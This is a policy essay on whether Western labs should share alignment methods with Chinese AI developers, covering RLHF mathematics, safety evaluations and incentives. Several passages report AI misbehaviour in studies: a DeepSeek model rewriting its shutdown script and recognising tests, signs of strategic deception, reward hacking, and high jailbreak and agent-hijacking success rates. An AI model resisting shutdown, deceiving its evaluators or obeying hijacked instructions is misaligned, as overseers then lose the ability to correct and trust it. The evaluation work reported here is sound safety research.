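# Should Western labs share alignment techniques with Chinese AI developers?

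## The techniques, the developers and the ways of sharing

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend and refuse what they forbid. Much of the research comes from a few Western companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with a growing group of Chinese developers. The dispute over whether to share techniques with these competitors is clearest when a Western lab's method makes models safer and also somewhat better at ordinary tasks.

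Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considered a hypothetical technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thought Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Someone who counts any gain in a Chinese model's capability as a loss would refuse to share it. The figures are only an illustration, since nobody can measure safety on a percentage scale, and a lab would have to guess both effects for a real technique.

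A Western lab can choose whether to share its alignment methods, because releasing a product does not pass them on. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each restrict access in China, and most leading American models are closed, meaning that their makers keep the design secret. Chinese developers' knowledge of Western safety work therefore depends heavily on what Western researchers publish, say in conversation or hand over.

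### The main kinds of safety work

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Most safety work starts from the resulting base model, which has learned a great deal but has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

Preference fine-tuning is further training on judgments of which of two answers to the same request is better. People, or another model standing in for them, make the judgments, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model on the judgments to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. The judges reward usefulness as well as harmlessness. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety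 Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give RLHF as their example of a capability externality, a gain in general ability that a safety method brings as a side effect.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so some labs replace part of them with written rules. The developer writes a document of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model can also use the document to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic published a version of this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The method works with whatever rules the developer chooses. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) points out that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values", and that a company could train a model to do so with the same steps.

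An evaluation tests a model without changing it. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as help someone design a pathogen, and others measure what it tends to do, such as evade an operator who tries to stop it. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Sheehan says methods of testing for dangerous capabilities are one of the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, but he adds that in some areas working out how to test for a capability comes close to working out how to build it.

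Safeguards stop people from misusing a model. The usual ones are refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests, and filters that scan its inputs and outputs. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI did this with its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model earned rewards, while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, and a filter on the company's servers can't screen what happens on copies running elsewhere.

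Interpretability researchers try to understand how billions of unlabelled multiplications inside a model produce an answer. They look for patterns of internal activity associated with a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answers change. They hope to catch problems that behavioural tests would miss, such as a model that behaves well only when there are signs of a test.

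Monitoring means checking what a model does while it is working. A second model or a person reads its output, follows its actions on a computer and often checks the reasoning it writes before answering. If something looks wrong, the monitor raises an alarm or halts the task. Monitoring matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with access to files, accounts and the internet.

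Chinese developers divide the field in much the same way. In October 2026, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, announced a safety team in its AI research unit, Seed. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), the team's programme includes safety training at the various stages of development, automated testing for vulnerabilities, and tools to monitor and explain what models do.

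### The Chinese developers

Seven organisations come up repeatedly. Five of them appear in a table of leading open-model labs in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American systems despite US limits on chip sales to China. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, makes the Qwen models. By March 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 100,000 modified versions of them. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. MiniMax concentrates on coding and agents, and has raised $619 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

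Luong's table is only partial and omits ByteDance, which belongs here because its Seed lab has a new safety and alignment team. Seed was looking for ten researchers and promised them computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get. AsiaOne reported that The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, had called Seed the first frontier lab in China with a standalone safety and alignment department. Some of the jobs are in San Jose, California, near the American labs.

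Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does a good deal of its own safety work. The newsletter Import AI described a roughly 100-page assessment in which the laboratory's researchers tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached findings similar to those of Western labs. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs an official working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

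Other lists differ a little. Remler's seven leading developers include Baidu and Tencent and leave out ByteDance and the Shanghai laboratory.

Most of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In September 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin) listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models and said most such models were Chinese. Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now releases the weights of some flagship models (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Moonshot's models are the largest. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, and in November 2026 *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily) called its successor, K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world.

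The open release of Chinese models may not last in its present form. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow but is not doing so now. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, likewise said that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

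If Alibaba adopted a better safety method, the effect would reach well beyond its own customers, because people all over the world can download Qwen. But those same people can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which is much harder to do with a closed model that runs on its maker's servers. Western researchers can already examine the internals of open Chinese models without asking permission. They can see the finished parameters but usually not how the model was trained, because most of the models that Luong calls open come without their training data.

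### A ladder of sharing

"Sharing" covers very different acts. The ladder below runs roughly from the least contact between people to the most.

1. A lab publishes a paper. OpenAI did so in 2022, when it described how it had used RLHF to turn a base model into one that followed instructions, and researchers in Beijing could read it as soon as anyone else. Papers travel in the other direction too. Moonshot put out a technical report along with Kimi K3.

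2. A lab or institute releases a tool. The British government's AI Safety Institute built Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and a Singaporean foundation built a similar one called Project Moonshot (no relation to the company). Bucknall and colleagues describe how an international network of such institutes used both in a trial round of testing.

3. Researchers discuss practice at a meeting. They can talk about what failed, which papers often leave out. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Concordia AI held a safety forum where the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen were among the speakers. Open weights and AI systems that improve themselves were on the agenda.

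4. A lab sends engineers to teach. The nearest example comes from inside China and involves no Western lab. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that employees of Chinese labs often take their group's safety courses. They now want to place their own staff inside the labs, to find and repair training tasks that a model can pass by cheating.

5. A lab hands over code or data. Often it hands them to everybody at once: Anthropic posted a large set of human preference judgments online in 2022, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released key infrastructure from Kimi K3's training. Outsiders can then check the material. When the Chinese company Xiaomi opened up its training tasks, two thirds of them turned out to have leaks in the logs of past code changes, by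 CMLKevin and Sun's account. Giving something to one particular rival is a different act, and the usual precedent for it is nuclear. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

6. Both sides do research together. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries, and that this extends to safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author at all. Larger joint projects exist as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors, next to researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment.

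Sharing work that is already published causes little argument, since nobody can take back a published paper. What a lab should publish next is more contentious. Whether a tool is safe to share depends on what it contains. Bucknall and colleagues think that general frameworks such as Inspect probably expose nothing sensitive about a country's infrastructure, but they warn that evaluations for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons knowledge involve information that could leak to the other side. The same distinction applies to meetings. Sheehan calls technical discussion of dangerous capabilities "delicate but doable", and suggests that participants fall back on broader approaches to testing if the details seem too risky.

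The sharpest disagreement is over the fourth and fifth rungs. A visiting engineer passes on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pick up by working with those who have it. Code saves the recipient the work of rebuilding a method from its description. Joint research is harder to place because much depends on who does it. Professors in the two countries routinely write papers together, but it would be new for a frontier lab in San Francisco and one in Beijing to develop a training method together, and most of the objections to sharing would apply in full.

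Labs can cooperate without sharing techniques. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties pursue a goal jointly, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and each pursues it alone. Two labs that promised to test their models for the ability to help design pathogens would be coordinating, even if neither showed the other its test questions.

### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

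Diplomats classify talks by who attends. Track I talks are between governments, such as those American and Chinese officials held on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Track II talks involve only non-officials, such as academics, company researchers and retired diplomats. They include the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Participants at the Venice meeting singled out methods for verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area for joint work. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet outside experts in a private capacity, so they can explore ideas without committing their governments to them.

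Sheehan would use the governmental dialogue (Track I) for sensitive exchanges and Track II for less sensitive ones. This is difficult because much of the practical knowledge belongs to companies. Officials in Track I meetings may never have trained a model, and the engineers at Track II meetings who know how a method works in practice usually have no authority to share it.

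## Do Chinese developers lack the know-how or the incentive?

Sharing a safety method helps only if the recipient wants to use it and doesn't already know how. A Chinese developer may already know how to train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but may not bother because nobody rewards it for doing so. Technical help from a Western lab can do little to change that incentive.

If Chinese labs lack the know-how, we would expect them to take the easy, well-documented precautions and struggle with the hard, undocumented ones. They would run tests but run them badly, and they would improve soon after getting access to a better method. If they lack the incentive, we would expect them to skip even easy precautions that anyone could copy from a published paper. They would do well wherever a regulator or a paying customer cares about the result, and they would change their practices when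 the rules change, without learning anything new.

A lack of incentive can also lead to a lack of know-how. A company that sees no reason to test for biological risks never hires people who would learn to do it, so after a few years it doesn't know how.

### How big the shortfall is

Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI count cited in Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases instead of companies and got a far lower figure. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match a published safety result to 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish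 safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of the 857, the result was out by launch day.

The counts are compatible. A company that publishes tests of one flagship model meets Concordia AI's standard, but every minor variant it releases without published tests counts against it in SemiAnalysis's total. Both counts also omit tests that companies ran but did not publish. Disclosure has been declining in general. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open major developers are about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index.

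The best-known tests of how the models behave come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the DeepSeek models V3.1, R1 and R1-0528. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the American models in the comparison as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) reports that R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models, and that standard jailbreaks drew harmful answers from it 94 percent of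 the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. TechRepublic gives similar jailbreak figures of 95 to 100 percent against 5 to 12 percent.

Newer Chinese models do better in some areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026. For the hijacking test, CAISI ran the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents, and planted the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, none of which succeeded. When an automated system devised new attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

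The model's refusals were uneven. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent, even with a jailbreak. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. (CAISI scored whether the model complied and in how much detail, and did not check whether the answers were right.) Z.ai itself had reported no results on safeguards.

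These comparisons are a little unfair as a measure of skill. CAISI ran the downloaded Chinese weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek puts on its own service, whereas the American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests had their makers' filters switched on. The results reasonably show what a stranger can obtain, but part of the gap reflects the decision to release the weights rather than what Chinese engineers know. That decision probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An American model in the 2025 comparison, gpt-oss, was also downloadable, and if TechRepublic's range includes it, an open model can resist jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did.

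Concordia AI's more recent *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from late November, tests the same model with and without extra guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not veto the findings. Safety had improved substantially since the April version. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would let an operator switch it off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this last result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

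The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a broader comparison, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and the panel includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
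|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba do respectably on current harms, a category that includes benchmark tests of everyday harmful output, and both beat Meta in it. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which mostly covers testing for dangerous capabilities. A lack of know-how or a lack of incentive could each explain this pattern, since dangerous-capability testing is the area where the least practice is public and where Chinese regulators have asked for the least.

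The results at the bottom of the table are more informative. xAI recruits from the same labour market as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can hire people who know how American labs do safety, but it still failed. Mistral, in Paris, came last. So a company can do very badly even when it has access to the know-how. However, the index rewards disclosure as well as conduct, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek returned the institute's questionnaire, so their scores may not reflect everything they do.

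These shortfalls matter more as the models improve. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's model well below the best models. Even so, TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 put the American lead in general capability at roughly eight months.

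### The methods are already public

Most of what a developer needs to align a current model has been published, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, and Chinese researchers have built on this work.

In 2023 a group at Peking University published Safe RLHF to address a weakness of the original method, which combines an answer's helpfulness and harmfulness in a single score. The group had people judge the two separately and trained two models on the judgments. One model gives each answer a reward *R* for helpfulness, and the other gives it a cost *C* for harm. Training then increases the average reward while keeping the average cost below a chosen limit *d*. The algorithm does this by maximising *R* − λ*C*, raising the weight λ when the average cost is above *d* and lowering it when the cost is below.

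DeepSeek doesn't need to be taught the reinforcement step of RLHF, since it has already found a way to do it with less computation. Usually, the developer trains an additional model, often as large as the main one, to estimate the main model's expected score on a request, and training rewards answers that beat the estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek published in 2024, does without this additional model. The main model writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer gets credit equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek trained R1 this way, including a final stage aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, and researchers in the West have since used the method widely.

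The Chinese research literature is also growing fast. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Concordia AI's count of 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, and paper counts don't measure quality. An older Concordia AI survey, covering April 2023 to May 2024, found less work on interpreting frontier models than on other topics. But talent in general isn't scarce. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States.

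Chinese engineers have also heard about the dangers. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese media pieces on four Western essays about advanced AI, including "AI 2027", a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the pieces were neutral in tone and that coverage of each of those two essays probably reached over a million readers. Officials read the technical work as well. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that a report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, cites a German research centre's working paper on jailbreaks. This shows awareness but not competence, because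 reading an essay about losing control of an AI agent doesn't teach anyone how to monitor one.

The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025 is more direct evidence about competence. For each type of risk, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that a model must not cross. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the accompanying tests as building on global best practice. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the tests covered 18 language models in seven risk areas and found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs of strategic deception in several.

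Any Chinese company could have adopted that framework or adapted one of the Western ones, which are also public. Almost a year later, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework. Z.ai had even promised to publish one when it signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. With so many examples available, a lack of know-how is a poor explanation for why these companies haven't published one.

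Chinese companies may still lack know-how that Chinese academics have. Concordia AI identified 28 key safety research groups in China, 20 of them at universities. But a developer in Beijing can close that gap by hiring from Tsinghua, which is easier than waiting for help from Western labs.

### What the papers leave out

The strongest argument for a real knowledge gap concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers want to know what a determined user could get a model to do, but a test shows only what the model did under the conditions tested. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full abilities, a process called elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model tools, allow repeated attempts, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

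Small details in how a model is tested can substantially change its score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt. CAISI also says that its scores on a standard software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the surrounding software, the instructions and how much the model may write. These are experienced testers using well-known public benchmarks. A lab running its first biology evaluation can go wrong in many more ways, and it has no published scores to compare its results with.

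Much of this is tacit knowledge. An experienced tester can tell from a transcript that a model gave up because a tool broke, or that the grading program is marking good answers wrong, but would find it hard to write down how. Sociologists have made the same point about the design of nuclear weapons. The evidence in AI safety is mostly anecdotal, so it is uncertain how much tacit knowledge matters there, but some of the know-how is clearly unpublished. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends that the two countries discuss how to organise tests but withhold the exact methods that draw out bad behaviour, because these could help a rival's development. This advice makes sense only if the methods aren't already public.

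The same essay argues that China lacks the technical infrastructure to measure catastrophic risks. In the United States, company teams, independent evaluators and government testers check one another's work. China has fewer such groups, but it does have some. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, already knew to look for some of the subtler problems in testing. In its DeepSeek assessment, it searched the logs for signs that the model knew it was in a test, refusals that would make it look less capable than it is, and cases where it had cheated.

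Chinese developers also have small safety teams, although reliable headcounts are hard to find. ByteDance's new alignment team, which has ten posts to fill, is about the only one with a public number. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes another unit with "safety" in its name, but the work it describes is mostly sourcing, cleaning, generating and checking training data. According to EconoTimes, the ChinaTalk writer Nick Corvino found that independent safety researchers have "basically no money", and Chinese law makes it hard for foreign charities to fund them.

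A small alignment team can't acquire much tacit knowledge. But companies choose the size of their teams, and Chinese developers found plenty of people to build models that trail the American frontier by only eight months. Their small alignment teams are therefore evidence that they lack know-how and that they lack it because they had little incentive to acquire it.

### What a careful lab gains in China

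Chinese regulators do make developers work on safety, as the regulators define it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and that the authorities still care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that political requirements increasingly appear in the technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain what individual companies and scientists can do.

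Censorship in Chinese models illustrates what a binding rule can achieve. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found heavy censorship in Chinese, at rates similar to those of the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Some of this may come from the model's Chinese training text, which censors had already filtered. Still, the model is most restrained in the language Chinese regulators care most about. Labs that can produce that result know a good deal about shaping what a model will and won't say.

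Chinese officials are paying attention to a wider range of AI risks. In September 2025 they updated their AI safety governance framework, which now covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the possibility that an AI system might copy itself beyond human control. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. CAICT has a central role in national standards, safety evaluations and company pledges. However, its testing programme is broad, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights items such as smartphones, coding models and development platforms. Thorbecke sees official concern moving from what systems can say to what they can do. So far there is more talk than policy, as the Foreign Affairs essay says, and a developer that ignores biological risk has little to fear from the state.

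Voluntary promises haven't filled the gap. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. That summer, companies renewed an earlier set of CAICT safety commitments through the association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven elsewhere, and nobody could penalise a company for falling short.

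Competition, however, pushes developers to release quickly. Around the Spring Festival in early 2026, Chinese labs released a series of open-weight models at a fraction of American prices. CNAS (2026) describes how Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu competed hard for users at the same time, putting their chatbots into holiday cash giveaways, shopping and the state broadcaster's gala. A few extra weeks of testing before such a launch could mean missing the holiday. Individual researchers feel the pressure too. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who reasoned that if he slowed down, other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway.

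A lab can also have the know-how and the incentive to do safety work but lack the computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia hardware, and American export controls raise the cost of making chips in China. Several people the Asia Society group met in Shanghai argued that the controls undermine safety by leaving labs with less computing power for testing. They also want the controls lifted, but they may be right about long agent tasks and repeated automated attacks, which use a lot of computing. A few thousand test questions take very little computing compared with a training run, though, so a shortage of chips can't explain why a lab would report no safety results at all.

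Open-weight release further weakens the incentive to build safeguards, because users can strip them out. Chinese labs still have strong commercial reasons to release weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent. Whether the reasons are commercial or strategic, a lab that profits from wide distribution has less reason to spend money on refusals that users can remove.

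Western labs face many of the same pressures. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some of them cited what competitors might do. But independent testers, litigants, journalists and European regulators hold Western labs accountable for carelessness, while Chinese labs mostly lack such outside scrutiny. This scrutiny works imperfectly, as the grades for xAI and Mistral show.

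### Testing for help with biological weapons

Biological testing is a good way to try to separate the two explanations because the tests range from very easy to very hard. The easiest is to run a public set of multiple-choice questions and publish the score. It is harder to check whether the model refuses sensitive requests, with and without jailbreaks, and harder still to measure how much the model helps a person. OpenAI published the design of an early study of this kind in January 2024. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students did tasks related to making a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The difference GPT-4 made was not statistically significant. The hardest tests are what the Foreign Affairs essay calls wet-lab proxy studies, in which people do harmless stand-in experiments in a real laboratory, some guided by an AI model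 and others using only the published literature.

A lab without know-how would do the easy steps and struggle with the later ones, while a lab without an incentive might not start at all. Z.ai seems to lack the incentive, since it reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, not even the simplest kind. This is only moderate evidence, because Z.ai may have run tests privately.

Comparing how one lab's model handles two subjects gives a better clue. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, so Z.ai knows how to train a model to refuse. The model was laxer about biology, and the training technique can't be the reason. One possibility is that nobody at Z.ai cared enough. Another is that biology requires harder judgments, because a question about a virus may come from a student or from someone planning harm, and someone who understands virology has to decide where to draw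 the line. In that case Z.ai would lack knowledge of biology more than of machine learning. China has biosecurity specialists a developer could consult, including some at Tianjin University who helped write an international code of conduct for biologists in 2021.

When DeepSeek wanted an outside assessment of V4 Pro in 2026, it could buy much of the know-how locally. It commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, which produced a competent evaluation. Concordia AI found that the model beat human baselines on selected biology benchmarks and might make some tasks easier for people without training, such as working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. But it tested the model through the public interface, using benchmarks and simulated attacks, and did not list any trial with people working in a laboratory, which is the most demanding kind of test.

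DeepSeek's next release will help show whether the company lacks know-how or incentive, because it now has a list of weaknesses from a tester it chose itself. If the weaknesses persist and the company hasn't visibly tried to fix them, incentive is more likely the problem. If it has tried and failed, it could use help.

If Beijing required a biological evaluation before any large release, the labs' response would be even more revealing. If every major lab produced sound evaluations within a few months, that would suggest they had lacked only the incentive. If the labs instead reported that their models were harmless, and CAISI or Concordia AI then got far more dangerous help from the same models, the labs would have been trying without knowing how. That comparison requires a developer's own result as well as an outsider's, and few developers' results are currently available.

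### Which shortfalls sharing could fix

On the present evidence, weak incentives explain more of the shortfall than a lack of know-how does. The precautions most often missing are the easiest and best documented ones, such as published test results, a written safety framework and a whistleblower policy. Chinese labs could adopt all of these without a Western engineer's help, but they need a regulator, an investor or a large customer to insist on it.

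Sharing helps most with the hardest parts of testing. A Western lab could explain how to tell whether a model that fails a task is incapable of it or underperforming, how to design a trial with human participants, and how to notice that a test is broken. It could also help with questions that have both innocent and dangerous uses, as long as the explanation itself isn't dangerous. A lab that has started testing seriously will run into these problems even if its motives are excellent.

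Preventing loss of control is different because the West has no finished method to share, so American and Chinese researchers would be looking for answers together. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported, based on its platform for monitoring frontier models, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers the control of highly advanced systems.

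The value of sharing a technique depends as much on who receives it as on the technique itself. Moonshot has already filtered hacking material out of a model's training data, ByteDance is hiring, and DeepSeek has paid for an outside assessment. Advice to these labs on which data to remove, or on how to keep a model useful afterwards, would reach people already working on the problem. At a lab with nobody responsible for safety, it would probably go unread.

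Sharing could help even where incentives are the main problem, because a ready-made tool reduces the work a precaution takes. A company in a price war won't build a biology test that takes three specialists six months, but it might run a packaged version that takes one engineer an afternoon, even if it cares only slightly about the result. This would work for labs that are already close to taking the precaution, but it wouldn't make any of them delay a launch because of what the test found.

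## How safety methods also make models more capable

Preference fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and also makes it better at ordinary work. The same training steps produce both effects, so a Western lab can't share one without the other.

### The mathematics of preference fine-tuning

OpenAI published the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, to imitate those answers. They then improved this reasonable starting model in three steps.

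Contractors first ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking compares every pair of answers in the set, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

Next they fitted a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward *r*. The method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B), through the logistic function:

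P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e to the power −1.5 is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 82 percent. If the contractor chose A, the prediction was good and training changes the rewards only a little. If the contractor chose B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's, and the adjustment is about four and a half times as large (0.82 against 0.18). After tens of thousands of prompts, the rewards predict people's choices fairly well.

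In the last step, training adjusts the main model so that its answers maximise, on average:

*r*(answer) − β log(*p*(new) / *p*(old))

Here *p*(old) is the probability of the answer under the starting model and *p*(new) is its probability now, so the penalty grows as the model drifts from the starting model. Without a penalty, the model tends to learn to produce answers that people dislike but that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A and B. With β at 0.5, training that fully maximised the formula would make A about 20 times as likely as B, because e to the power 1.5/0.5 is about 20. With β at 1.5, A would be less than three times as likely.

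These formulas train the model toward whichever answer the contractors prefer, whether or not the choice concerns safety. If they prefer a polite refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, the model learns to refuse. If they prefer a program that runs to one that crashes, the model learns to write better code. If they prefer an answer that repeats the Communist Party's account of an event to one that contradicts it, the model learns political obedience. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls RLHF directly dual use for this reason.

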